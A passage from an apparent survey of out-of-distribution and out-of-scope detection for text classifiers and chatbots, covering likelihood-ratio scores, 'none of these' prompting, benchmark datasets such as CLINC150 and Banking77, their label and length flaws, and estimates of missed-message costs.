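| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0.8% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 75.5% | 100% | 0.1% |
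| SNIPS requests | Two unseen intents | 91.2% | 99.3% | 2.9% |
| ROSTD requests | OOD requests | 96.0% | 99.4% | 2.3% |
| CLINC150 requests | OOD requests | 82.1% | 91.7% | 38.4% |
| SMS messages | SMS spam | 96.0% | 86.6% | 48.7% |
| Enron emails | Email spam | 72.1% | 99.1% | 4.3% |

The 0.8% for likelihood alone results from the familiar length problem. Length may help the ratio in this test. If fine-tuning adds 0.2 to the log-probability of every token, a 300-token post gains 60 and a 20-token extract gains 4, even though both fit the fine-tuned model equally well. But the ratio worked just as well on IMDB, where the OOD texts are also long, so it must also detect something about the content.

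CLINC150 was the hardest of the intent datasets. Mahalanobis distance on a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which uses the labels, had an FPR95 of 9%, compared with 38% for the ratio. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more on this dataset because it has so many intents. So a developer who has labels is better off using them, and the ratio is more attractive when there are none.

The ratio did worse than plain likelihood on SMS spam. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to spammers' deliberate misspellings, which make their messages unlike the ordinary language that the base model represents. Suppose a genuine message has an average log-likelihood of −4 per token under the base model and −3 after fine-tuning, while a misspelt spam message averages −8 and −7. Plain likelihood separates the two, but fine-tuning has raised both by 1 per token, so the ratio can't separate messages of the same length.

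Very short inputs are also difficult. Zhang and colleagues tested a Llama model fine-tuned for mathematics on general yes-or-no questions. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 13%. Letting the model answer and scoring the answer given the question raised AUROC to 75%. The answers could reveal the mathematical fine-tuning. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the model calculated the percentage of states that have them. However, the best version of the method depends on the model. With a model fine-tuned on law, the same score failed badly, and the ratio for the answer alone worked much better.

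Running two large models on every message also takes a lot of computation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still presents the LLaMA study and this likelihood ratio as main results on detecting out-of-distribution text with large language models, although both used models from 2023.

### Asking a model to choose "none of these"

Many developers no longer train a classifier. Instead, they prompt a large language model with the message and a list of labels, which can include "none of these". *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) uses prompts that list the intents, define an out-of-scope label and include the earlier turns of the conversation. The model's answer is the detection result, with no separate score or threshold.

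Ordinary accuracy tests don't show whether a large language model can recognize that none of the listed labels is right, because the right label is always on the list. *LLMs' Classification Performance is Overclaimed* (2024) therefore removes the right label and checks what the model does. One version includes "none-of-them" among the options, another mentions it only in the instructions, and a third gives no hint that the right label may be missing.

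Early results were poor. In *Linguistic Intelligence in Large Language Models for Telecommunications* (2024), the open models Llama-2 and Zephyr had to label texts as "Security", "Non-security" or "Undefined", and neither ever chose "Undefined". The prompt didn't define the classes, which may have contributed. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) replaced the correct answer to multiple-choice questions with "None of the above". No model except GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini chose it more than 48.5% of the time in any setting.

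Some small models still fail this test. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that, on questions that require several facts, Qwen2.5-7B chose "None of the Above" in only 3.2% of the cases where it was correct. In 67.5% of cases it chose a well-known name instead. Larger models seem to do better. Among the 28 models in *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), larger ones such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B had the highest scores, with or without the extra option.

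Multiple-choice questions are an imperfect substitute for text classification. Rejecting four wrong capitals of Australia requires knowing the right one, whereas rejecting a football question only requires recognizing that it fits none of the banking intents. Removing the correct answer also leaves options designed to look plausible. The low scores may therefore overstate how often a model would assign a football question to a banking intent, though they are more relevant to near-OOD messages.

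*OffTopicEval* (2025) is closer to the case of the banking assistant. It gives models a specific job and tests whether they accept requests that fit the job and refuse others. All the models tested were unreliable, including the strongest. Adding a reminder of either the user's query or the assistant's instructions to the prompt substantially improved refusals. Because wording has such a large effect, a result for one prompt may not hold for another.

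*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) runs a similar test on newer models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. It removes the correct option from multiple-choice questions and requires the model to answer "ABSTAIN". It also examines the effect of different prompts and scoring rules. But the figures above all come from older or smaller models, so they are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

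A "none of these" answer also gives the developer less control than an OOD score. A bank that wants fewer false alarms can adjust the score's threshold and calculate the effect on past messages, but if it relies on a prompt, it has to reword the prompt and rerun the test. For a fair comparison with other detectors, researchers need to report both the share of OOD messages the model rejects and the share of ID messages it rejects by mistake.

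Some researchers give the model more specific alternatives than "none of these". *Coarse-to-Fine Open-Set Graph Node Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) applies this approach to linked texts. For difficult cases, its method first asks a language model to group the known classes into broader categories, then uses possible classes outside the known list as alternatives. A banking assistant could similarly offer "mortgage application" alongside its real intents and treat that answer as OOD. This might be easier for a model, but it depends on guessing what kinds of requests users will make.

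Another reason to combine methods is to save computing. *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a system that passes a message to a large language model only when a smaller classifier is uncertain. The saving should be large if most messages are routine. The system will probably fail on OOD messages that the first classifier confidently gets wrong, since those would never reach the larger model.

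### What "out of distribution" means for a language model

For a classifier trained from scratch, the training data define what is ID. This definition does not work well for a large language model, because its developers may not disclose the pretraining data, which probably cover nearly every topic. The data may also include the usual test sets. *LUNA* (2023), a framework for analysing language models, similarly considers the conventional notion of distribution shift less applicable to them because the boundaries between their tasks are unclear.

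Researchers who want text that a model has never seen may have to train the model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) does this with a small model and simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no spelling mistakes, so versions with added typos are new to the model. The experiment is clean, but nobody could repeat it with a commercial model.

Most of the work above avoids the problem by choosing a different reference. Uppaal and colleagues state that ID refers to the task data, not the pretraining data. For a classifier, the reference can be the list of labels. In authorship attribution, for example, *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems* (2026) describes the task as separating known writers from impostors. An impostor's text is OOD even if its language is ordinary and the model saw many similar texts in pretraining.

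The other possible reference is the application's normal traffic, the messages it usually receives. The two references can give different results. A balance enquiry in heavy dialect fits a supported intent but may look unlike the usual messages, while "thanks, bye" may be very common without fitting any intent. A prompt with a "none of these" option uses the list of labels, and a distance-based detector uses stored examples of traffic, so one probably can't replace the other.

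*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) applies the second definition to the safety of language models. Its detector trains only on about 40,000 ordinary, harmless prompts and flags anything unusual as a possible threat. It uses three embedding models to measure where each new prompt lies relative to its neighbours. When set to catch 95% of the harmful texts in OffensEval, a set of offensive posts, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best competing method.

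That comparison probably makes the task look easier than it is. The safe texts were instructions to an assistant and the offensive ones were social media posts, so the detector could succeed partly by recognising the style of a tweet. A fairer test would include harmless tweets. Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer wrongful refusals than traditional methods on a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, which suggests that the detector responds to more than style. But their premise that harmful prompts must be unusual is doubtful, since someone can ask for dangerous instructions in ordinary language.

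Normal traffic also changes over time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the goals, prompts and tools around a language model can shift even when the texts look familiar, and compares checking for this to monitoring a moving system. If a bank starts offering mortgages, it has to add new intents to its list and new messages to its stored examples. Otherwise its detector will keep rejecting questions the bank now wants to answer.

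## The test sets available for text and what they can measure

To test a detector, researchers need out-of-distribution (OOD) texts, which the classifier was not built to handle. Lang and colleagues sort the available datasets by where these texts come from. In some datasets, people wrote the OOD texts or labelled them by hand. For others, researchers leave some classes of an ordinary classification dataset out of training, or take the OOD texts from a different dataset. Each method leaves clues in the texts, such as their length, and a detector can get a high score from these clues alone.

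The table lists eight common datasets, all in English.

| Dataset | Kind of text | ID texts | Classes | OOD texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLINC150 | Requests to an assistant, ten domains | 22,500 | 150 | 1,200, written by crowd workers |
| ROSTD | Requests about alarms, reminders and weather | 43,323 | 12 | 4,590, written by annotators |
| STAR | Turns in conversations, several domains | 27,510 | 150 | 1,594, labelled by hand |
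| SM Calendar Flow | Turns in conversations with a calendar assistant | 66,585 | 44 | 4,966, labelled by hand |
| Banking77 | Questions from bank customers | 13,083 | 77 | None |
| StackOverflow | Titles of programming questions | 20,000 | 20 | None |
| News Category | HuffPost headlines | about 210,000 | 42 | None |
| 20 Newsgroups | Posts to discussion groups | about 18,000 | 20 | None |

The last four have no OOD texts of their own, so researchers hold out some of the classes. The StackOverflow titles are a selection from about 3.4 million, according to *A Clustering Framework for Unsupervised and Semi-supervised New Intent Discovery* (2023). (Lang and colleagues give this dataset 22 classes, but other papers give 20.)

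### How Larson and colleagues collected CLINC150

Larson and colleagues at the company Clinc paid crowd workers 20 cents per task. Workers first wrote questions and commands for an AI assistant on a given subject. The researchers grouped these by hand into 150 intents, 15 in each of ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking. To get more examples of each intent, they asked workers to rephrase a request or respond to a scenario, such as "pretend you need to book a flight, what would you say?" (from *oos-eval*, Clinc's repository for the data). Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation and 30 for testing.

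Some of the OOD requests were mistakes by workers who tried to write a request for one of the 150 intents but wrote one that fitted none of them. Workers wrote the others in response to prompts on subjects that the researchers had found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. No prompt supplied more than four requests, which kept the set varied.

Only about 69% of the requests that workers wrote for these OOD prompts were OOD. The rest matched a supported intent, so the researchers needed detailed knowledge of all 150 intents to check the requests. They still missed some errors, such as the weather request mentioned earlier.

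Larson and colleagues also kept all of a worker's supported requests in the same part of the data, so that a classifier would not be tested on phrasing it had learned from the same worker. They divided the OOD requests by prompt for a similar reason. Two later papers depart from the original division of the supported requests. *A Clustering Framework* divides them 8:1:1, and *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* divides them 6:1:3. If these new divisions were random, the same worker's requests could appear in both training and test data.

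Some papers that use CLINC150 don't test OOD detection. *A Clustering Framework* drops the OOD requests because they have no intent labels. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) keeps them as a "none" class and notes that two earlier papers on clustering with language models left these requests out.

The data are also tidier than real messages. Larson and colleagues put everything in lower case and removed the final punctuation. Every request has a single intent, so nobody asks to pay a bill and hear the football scores in one message. An assistant would have to accept one half of such a message and reject the other, which a single OOD score can't do.

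How close the OOD requests are to the supported ones depends on which domains the system covers. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of the OOD requests and found four about banking and none about credit cards. Larson and colleagues describe the OOD requests as often similar in topic to the supported ones. Both descriptions could be right. If each of the ten domains accounted for 4% of the OOD requests, 40% would concern a supported domain. But a bank's assistant covers only one or two domains, so almost all of the requests would be far-OOD for it.

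### ROSTD and the dialogue datasets

To build ROSTD, Gangal and colleagues took an existing set of requests and recruited annotators to write the OOD sentences. The annotators saw five examples of each supported intent, could view more, and had to write sensible English sentences that matched none of those intents. Two other people then judged each sentence, and a third settled any disagreement.

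About a third of the sentences are what Gangal and colleagues call underspecified queries, such as "On what website can I order medication?" Another 28% are subjective questions ("What color goes well with navy blue?"), and 21% ask for actions well beyond the assistant's abilities ("fix a pot of coffee").

The checks probably make the labels quite reliable, but the annotators knew what the assistant could do and were trying to write requests outside it. Real users usually don't know, so they are more likely to ask for something just outside the supported list, such as an alarm change the assistant can't make. CLINC150 may include more of these near misses, because some of its OOD requests were failed attempts at a supported intent. ROSTD is also too easy to be very useful for comparing current models, since RoBERTa with Mahalanobis distance already reached an AUROC of 99.8%.

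STAR and SM Calendar Flow consist of whole conversations. In *GOLD*, Chen and Yu (2021) adapted both for OOD detection using labels already in the data. From STAR they chose turns labeled "ambiguous" or "out-of-scope". From SM Calendar Flow they chose turns labeled "Fence", which marks places where the user has strayed too far from what the system can discuss. They also removed greetings and similar remarks.

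STAR contains two different kinds of OOD example. In an out-of-scope request, the user asks for something the system doesn't offer. An ambiguous turn may be an ordinary sentence that makes no sense at that point in the conversation. A single score for the whole dataset doesn't show which kind a detector missed, so researchers should report a separate score for each.

The STAR test set is also small, with 168 OOD examples. If a detector catches 80% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 6 percentage points either way. With CLINC150's 1,000 OOD test requests, the margin would be about 2.5 points.

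### Holding out classes

Holding out classes takes little effort. The ID and OOD texts come from the same source, so their style and length are usually similar, which removes some of the clues that make other tests too easy. In the version of News Category that Baran and colleagues used, the ID headlines averaged 9.95 words and the OOD headlines 9.77.

However, the result can depend heavily on which classes the researchers leave out. Gangal and colleagues tested their generative classifier on SNIPS with five random choices of held-out intents. Its false-alarm rate averaged 45%, with a standard deviation of 19 points. On ROSTD, where the OOD sentences are fixed, its standard deviation was only 1 point. Two papers that hold out different SNIPS intents could therefore report very different results for the same detector.

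Larson and colleagues also object that held-out classes form a few coherent groups, while real OOD requests can be about anything. Zhang and colleagues were more concerned that CLINC150's own OOD requests were too unlike the supported ones, so they built a harder test from the dataset's banking and credit-card domains. They kept ten intents in each domain and held out five similar ones. In banking, for example, they kept "pay bill" and "account blocked" but held out "bill due" and "freeze account".

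With five training examples per intent, RoBERTa rejected 97% of CLINC150's general OOD requests but only 78% of those from the held-out banking intents. The comparison is fair because it classified 84% of the supported requests correctly in both tests. The smaller gap on credit cards (97% against 87%) is misleading because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold separately for each test, and the one for similar intents reduced accuracy on supported requests from 81% to 65%.

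Precision is the share of rejected messages that really are OOD. In banking, RoBERTa's precision was 93% for the general requests and 79% for the similar ones, but most of this difference arises because there were 1,000 general OOD requests and only 350 similar ones. The figures imply that RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 75 supported requests in each test. With only 350 general requests, its precision would have been about 82%.

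Shared keywords don't fully explain the missed requests. Zhang and colleagues took the pairs of intents that RoBERTa confused most often and hid the five most common words that each pair shared. In a question about when to pay a water bill, the most informative words left were "what day" and "my water". RoBERTa still assigned the question to the "bill balance" intent with 84% confidence.

### When held-out classes overlap

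A held-out class is a fair test only if people can tell it apart from the remaining classes. Banking77 often fails this condition. Ying and Thomas (2022), in *Label Errors in BANKING77*, searched its 10,003 training questions for labels that looked wrong. They flagged 965 questions by comparing each label with a classifier's predictions, and 590 by looking for pairs of questions with very similar embeddings but different labels. Together, the two methods flagged 1,428 different questions, or 14%.

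The true error rate may well be lower, because Ying and Thomas did not check all the flagged questions by hand. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used the first method on ten datasets of images, text and audio, then had people check the flagged labels. Only 51% were wrong. Ying and Thomas also found that accuracy rose from 88% to 92% when they removed the flagged questions, but they removed them from the test data as well as the training data, so some of the gain may have come from leaving out difficult questions.

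Even so, their examples reveal a problem for OOD tests. "How long will it take for me to get my card?" is labelled "card arrival", while "Can you tell me how long it takes for a new card to come?" is labelled "card delivery estimate". Zhang and colleagues made an OOD version of Banking77 by holding out 27 of the 77 intents at random. They kept "card arrival" and held out "card delivery estimate", so the first question counts as ID and the second as OOD, although they mean the same thing. The question "how many days processing new card?" also counts as OOD, because its label, "contactless not working", was held out.

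A detector that treated all three questions alike would be scored as wrong under the labels, even though that would be the right behavior in practice. These questions come from the training data, so Zhang and colleagues may not have used them as test questions, but the test questions for these intents are probably similar. Researchers could avoid most of the problem by holding out whole groups of related intents, such as all those about card delivery.

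StackOverflow may have the same weakness, since *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method* describes its classes as overlapping substantially in meaning. For News Category, Baran and colleagues merged similar categories, reducing the number from 42 to 17. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* kept the original categories and treated all but the five largest as OOD. That test is harder, but some of the difficulty may come from headlines that could fit either an ID or an OOD category.

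### Borrowed texts and their clues

Taking OOD texts from another dataset avoids overlapping classes if the two datasets cover different subjects. But two datasets usually differ in many other ways. Arora and colleagues trained a word-count classifier on both ID and OOD texts, which shows how well vocabulary alone distinguishes them.

| How the OOD texts differ | Number of pairs | AUROC of the word-count classifier |
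|---|---|---|
| Held-out news categories | 1 | 72.0% |
| Held-out classes of Wikipedia descriptions (DBPedia) | 1 | 99.6% |
| Reviews from another dataset | 6 | 99.8% to 100% |
| Sentence pairs from another dataset | 6 | 96.7% to 99.8% |
| Sentence pairs from another genre of MNLI | 20 | 92.7% to 99.4% |

Vocabulary separates the borrowed texts almost perfectly, so a high score on them doesn't prove that a detector captures their meaning. The DBPedia result shows that held-out classes can be just as easy to separate when their subjects clearly differ.

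However, the word-count classifier trained on OOD examples. Ordinary detectors don't, so they have to detect OOD text without having learned which differences matter. On SST-2 and Yelp reviews, the word-count classifier had an AUROC of 99.8%, but maximum softmax probability (MSP) had only 57.5%. A particular detector can therefore do badly on a pair of datasets that is easy to separate in principle.

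Length is an even simpler clue, since SST-2 extracts average about 10 words and IMDB reviews 231 in Baran and colleagues' data. Total log-probability, not divided by length, failed completely on this pair. Reversing the score would bring its AUROC close to 100%, but it would still mostly measure length.

In Baran and colleagues' experiment on news headlines, the headlines and the extracts borrowed from SST-2 both average about 10 words. Nearest-neighbour distance still had an AUROC of 96.4% on SST-2, compared with 99.8% on the much longer IMDB reviews, so length can't be the main reason for the high scores in that experiment. Any paper that uses borrowed texts could run a similar check by reporting how well word count alone detects them.

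In another experiment, Arora and colleagues controlled length directly by adding 25 to 200 words of unrelated text to SST-2 extracts. They added Wikipedia passages to the ID examples and online comments to the OOD examples. The original reviews came from the same dataset and the additions were the same length, so the main difference was the source of the added text. Perplexity detected the OOD examples better as the additions grew longer, while MSP was less sensitive to the additions. The texts are unnatural, but the cause of the result is much clearer than in a comparison of SST-2 with IMDB.

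### What users are likely to send

Many borrowed tests give a classifier texts from an entirely different task, such as pairs of sentences for a model that rates film reviews. Arora and colleagues left out such cases, reasoning that users generally know what a system is for. That assumption is reasonable for a review classifier with a clearly labelled form, but less convincing for a document-processing system, where someone may upload the wrong file, or for a chat assistant, which can receive almost anything.

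Near-OOD requests are probably still the more important test for an assistant. Chen and Yu found that many OOD examples in the validation data from their dialogue datasets were questions the agent couldn't handle. A bank's customer seems more likely to ask its assistant about mortgages than to paste in a film review.

The datasets also cover a narrow range of language. Requests in ROSTD and SNIPS average about 7 words, and Banking77 questions about 12. A detector that works on these short texts may fail on a long complaint that mentions several problems before the request. 20 Newsgroups has longer texts, averaging 407 words in the politics groups, but its posts date from the 1990s and are unlike messages to an assistant.

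Languages other than English appear mostly as OOD data, if at all. Baran and colleagues took a dataset of 17 languages, kept only the texts in non-English languages that use the Latin alphabet, and tested whether a classifier of English headlines would reject them. This test is useful for an English-only system, but a bank with Spanish-speaking customers needs to know whether its detector can separate supported from unsupported requests in Spanish, which requires ID and OOD examples in that language. MILTOOD-C, the four-language benchmark mentioned earlier, partly meets this need.

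### Texts the model has already seen

Leakage is another possible problem, because a model's pretraining data may include the test texts. Most of these datasets have been public for years. CLINC150's repository contains the OOD requests together with their labels, so the web data used to train a language model could include both.

The effect of memorisation would depend on the detector. A likelihood-based detector might score a memorised text as familiar whether it was ID or OOD. A model prompted to choose an intent or "none of these" might have memorised the right answer. A distance-based detector compares each text with stored ID examples, so it might be affected much less if the model had seen all the texts equally often.

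No study cited here measures how much leakage changes OOD results on text, so the size of the problem is unknown. Even very rare categories may not be new to a model, as Lin and colleagues point out for models that take images and text together. The safest test for text would use requests that people wrote after the model's training ended, though it would need regular replacement.

### Image test sets have similar faults

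OpenOOD, the shared codebase for image detectors, provides a standard set of tests arranged by difficulty, which text research lacks. It divides OOD images into near and far groups. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, for example, CIFAR-100 is near-OOD and images of house numbers are far-OOD. Version 1.5 also includes covariate-shifted images, which show the known classes in an unusual form, such as blurred photographs or drawings.

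Baran and colleagues modelled their near and far groups on this kind of image benchmark. The two fields differ most in how they treat covariate shift. In OpenOOD, a detector should accept a blurred picture of a known class. In the text experiments on background shift, a detector should reject a business review if the classifier was trained on film reviews, even though the classes are the same. A detector that is very sensitive to style would therefore do well on the text test and badly on the image test. Before comparing results from the two fields, researchers need to check whether each test requires the detector to accept or reject such inputs.

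A text version of OpenOOD's approach would be easy to build from existing data. A test for a film-review classifier could treat business reviews as inputs to accept and news articles as inputs to reject. Nearest-neighbour distance, which separated film reviews from business reviews so well, might do much worse on this test.

Image test sets have labeling errors too. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set are wrong, compared with an average of at least 3.3% across the ten datasets they examined. A wrong label matters for OOD detection if the picture shows something outside all the known classes, but not necessarily if it shows one known class labeled as another, because that picture is still ID.

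Borrowed images can also differ in superficial ways, as texts do in length. The share of black pixels was enough to distort the likelihood scores described earlier, and shrinking photographs to 32 by 32 pixels may leave traces in them. Some image tests are as unrealistic as the text ones, since few people would give a picture of a house number to a classifier of animals and vehicles.

*OODBench*, by Lin and colleagues, has about 40,000 yes-or-no examples. It covers common objects that are unimportant in the scene or have an unusual form, rather than unseen categories. Lin and colleagues use several CLIP-type models to find objects that match the picture poorly. If the models agree that an object is OOD, it goes into the hard group, and if they disagree, it goes into the easier one. People then check the results.

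All ten vision-language models tested did worse on these examples than on ordinary ones. Part of the drop probably comes from the selection, which favours objects that are already difficult for similar models. The benchmark is still useful for finding weaknesses, but it measures recognition of difficult objects more than the ability to reject unknown ones.

### Text anomaly benchmarks

Several larger collections of text tests have appeared since 2024 under the name "anomaly detection." In most, a pretrained model turns each text into an embedding, and a general-purpose detector then finds unusual embeddings.

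*NLP-ADBench* (2024) compares 19 methods on eight datasets. Methods with separate embedding and detection steps did better than those that learn both together. OpenAI's embeddings did particularly well with LUNAR, a detector that learns from the distances between a text and its nearest neighbours. Nearest-neighbour distance has also given good results in OOD detection. *TAD-Bench* (2025), which reviews the earlier work, reports that no method was best on every dataset.

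*TAD-Bench* tests combinations of embeddings and detectors on spam, fake news and offensive language. The best embedding depended on the task, and embeddings helped more when the anomalies had an explicit pattern. That is plausible, because spam often has recognisable wording, while a false news story can look exactly like a true one.

These tests are closer to one-class anomaly detection than to OOD detection for classifiers, so there are no class probabilities or logits from which to compute scores such as MSP and energy. The two tasks also differ in what counts as an anomaly. Spam is an anomaly in a collection of ordinary messages, but it is one of the two known classes for a spam filter. A good result on spam therefore doesn't show that a detector would flag an unsupported banking request.

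The datasets can still be useful to OOD researchers. Most of those in *NLP-ADBench* come from existing classification tasks, so where the normal texts cover several classes, researchers could restore the class labels and train a classifier on those texts. They would then have to check for overlapping classes and differences in length, as with any other held-out or borrowed test.

*Text-ADBench* (2025) offers a way to save some of this work. Its table of results, with a row for each method and a column for each dataset, has low rank, which means that a few underlying patterns account for most of the numbers. In the simplest case, every row is a multiple of the others. If method A scores 60, 80 and 70 on three datasets, and method B scores 66 and 88 on the first two, then B should score about 77 on the third. Real results involve more than one pattern, but the benchmark's experiments show that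 past results can predict the performance of a new method, or of existing methods on a new dataset, quite well.

If the same is true of OOD detection, researchers would learn little from more datasets of the usual kind, because they could predict most of the results. A dataset of a different kind, such as long messages with several requests or near-OOD questions in Spanish, would be more valuable. Predictions would be less reliable there, because they depend on the new texts resembling those in earlier tests.

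## Evidence from applied text classifiers on what missed inputs cost

To estimate the harm from weak detection, a company needs to know how many OOD messages arrive, how many the detector misses, and how much harm each miss does. Studies of chatbots give usable figures for the first two, but for the third, researchers mostly say what they expect to happen.

### What people send to chatbots

For *HINT3*, Arora, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2020) collected the first messages that real users sent to three live chatbots over 15 days. (Gaurav Arora is not the Arora whose tests of semantic and background shift appear above.) Experts on each business had written the training examples. Annotators labelled each user message with a supported intent or marked it as OOD.

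| Chatbot | Intents | Training examples | Real messages | Share OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mattress shop | 21 | 328 | 397 | 42% |
| Fitness supplements shop | 28 | 600 | 991 | 54% |
| Online gaming | 59 | 471 | 983 | 72% |

By comparison, 18% of the requests in CLINC150's test data are OOD. The labelling rules account for some of the difference, because the annotators of the chatbot messages counted as OOD any message that mixed languages or used a non-Latin script, whatever the user asked. They agreed on only 73% to 80% of messages, so the exact shares are uncertain, but OOD messages were clearly common on these chatbots.

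Some of the requests were close to the company's business, such as "Can diabetic patient have it", which was sent to the supplements shop. In CLINC150, Larson and colleagues tried to imitate this kind of request, which comes from users who only partly know what a system can do.

The researchers ran the messages through four chatbot platforms and a BERT classifier. All four platforms matched "How will u deliver with this LockDown in place ?" to the intent for checking whether the shop delivers to a postcode. A customer worried about the lockdown would presumably have been asked for a postcode.

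### How many of these messages detectors miss

*Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector in IBM's chatbot platform, which more than 10,000 business customers use. The farther a message is from the nearest training example, the more the detector reduces the classifier's confidence. At a distance of 0.6, it multiplies the confidence by 0.4, so 0.9 becomes 0.36, and the platform would still accept the message because its default threshold is 0.2. At a distance of 0.8, the same confidence would fall to 0.18, and the platform would reject the message.

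On the three HINT3 chatbots, this method had an average FPR95 of 71%, compared with 74% for the classifier's confidence alone. At the threshold Qian and colleagues applied, the method caught 55% of the OOD messages and gave 69% of the supported ones the right intent. The threshold matters more on a commercial platform than in a research paper because few chatbot builders on the platform change the default.

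*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* reports results from a dialogue system at the company Telepathy Labs that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day. The researchers labelled 6,492 past messages by hand. In one test, they sent every message and its three most likely intents to Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter language model, which could pick one intent or reject all three. It caught 40% of the OOD messages without fine-tuning and 70% with it. In both cases, about half of the messages it rejected were valid.

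The fine-tuning needed no OOD messages. For each training message, the researchers made one example that included the right intent among the choices and another that offered three wrong intents, with "out of scope" as the correct answer. This is an easy way to teach a model to reject a list of wrong intents, but the missing intent is always one the company already supports.

### Measured misses and anticipated harm

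None of these studies tracked what users did after a wrong answer, such as whether they asked again, complained or went to a competitor. The Telepathy Labs researchers expect missed inputs to cause wrong responses, loss of trust and eventually system failures, but they measured only whether the model chose the right label.

The usual business measure may not reveal the harm from missed OOD messages. According to Qian and colleagues, companies judge a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of conversations that it doesn't hand to a person for quality reasons. If a customer gets a useless answer and gives up, the conversation would count as contained, so a chatbot that misses more OOD messages could score higher.

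Qian and colleagues monitored their detector on 10% of live traffic for months before users saw its results. For more than 85% of messages, the classifier's top confidence changed by less than 10%. This stability was useful to customers who had built their chatbots around the old confidence values, but it doesn't measure how many OOD messages the new detector missed.

Deployment data are also missing for document routing. Baran and colleagues had a document-routing system in mind, but all their results come from public datasets. None of the studies cited here covers clinical text, so they provide no evidence of the harm a missed message would do in a hospital. A company with enough traffic could measure the harm by switching a detector on for a random half of conversations and comparing complaints and repeat enquiries between the two halves.

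### Ten thousand messages a day

Without such data, a company can at least use benchmark error rates to estimate how many valid messages a detector will send to human review and how many OOD messages it will miss. Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages a day, of which 500 (5%) are OOD and 9,500 are valid. If the threshold accepts 95% of valid messages, the other 475 go to human review every day, whichever detector the company uses.

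The table uses the FPR95 figures from the appendix to Baran and colleagues' benchmark, where the classifier sorts news headlines. The near-OOD texts are headlines from held-out news classes, and the far-OOD texts are IMDB film reviews.

| OOD texts | Detector | FPR95 | OOD missed | OOD caught | Messages to review | Reviews per OOD message caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out news classes | MSP | 82.3% | 412 | 88 | 563 | 6.4 |
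| Held-out news classes | Nearest neighbours | 73.9% | 370 | 130 | 605 | 4.7 |
| Film reviews | MSP | 19.6% | 98 | 402 | 877 | 2.2 |
| Film reviews | Nearest neighbours | 0.2% | 1 | 499 | 974 | 2.0 |

Nearest-neighbour distance detects far-OOD texts very well, but it misses almost three quarters of the OOD messages from the held-out classes, and reviewers read 4.7 messages for each of these it catches. If reviewing valid messages brings no benefit, the detector is worth using on such messages only when the harm from misrouting one outweighs the work of reviewing 4.7 messages.

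Some of those reviews would probably help, because the classifier also makes mistakes on valid messages. Baran and colleagues' classifier labeled 82.4% of ID headlines correctly, so without a detector it would misroute about 1,670 of the 9,500 valid messages. Even if all 475 rejected messages were among these, nearly 1,200 errors would remain, about three times the number of missed OOD messages. In this example, halving the classifier's error rate on valid messages would prevent more mistakes than a perfect OOD detector.

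If instead 54% of the 10,000 messages are OOD, as at the supplements shop, nearest-neighbour distance misses about 3,990 of the 5,400 OOD messages at the near-OOD rate and sends only 230 valid messages to review. The near-OOD rate is probably more realistic for a chatbot, since Qian and colleagues measured 71% on HINT3.

### A high AUROC with poor service

AUROC can be misleading for this company. On film reviews, ViM had an AUROC of 90.6%, but its FPR95 was 86.5%, so it would miss about 433 of the 500 OOD messages. That is more than MSP misses on the much harder news classes.

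The two figures are compatible because AUROC averages over all thresholds, while the company uses only one. Suppose every OOD message scores higher than 9% of the valid messages and lower than the other 91%. The AUROC is then 91%. But a threshold that rejects only the lowest-scoring 5% of valid messages lets every OOD message through. To catch them all, the company would have to reject 9% of its valid messages, or 855 a day instead of 475. That might be acceptable, but the company could discover this option only by looking at the scores of real OOD messages.

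Results can also change when the company retrains its classifier. For MSP on film reviews, the standard deviation of FPR95 across Baran and colleagues' five training runs was 19 points, nearly as large as the average. The number of missed messages, 98 in the table, could easily be close to 0 or close to 200 after the next update.

### A measured gain from abstaining

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, measured how many more questions a system can answer if it gets better at choosing when to abstain. They trained BERT to find answers in passages from SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They then tested it on an equal mixture of SQuAD questions and questions from another dataset, such as one based on news articles or trivia.

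Their method trains a second, small model to predict whether BERT's answer is right. This model uses only seven numbers: the lengths of the passage and the answer, and BERT's five highest probabilities. It was trained on SQuAD questions and 1,600 questions from a third dataset, included to represent the unusual questions a developer can foresee. The table gives the share of questions the system could answer while keeping its accuracy at 80% or 90%, averaged over 20 combinations of datasets.

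| Method | Answered at 80% accuracy | Answered at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT's own confidence | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| BERT's own confidence, after training BERT on the third dataset too | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and the third dataset | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect knowledge of which answers are wrong | 74.9% | 66.6% |

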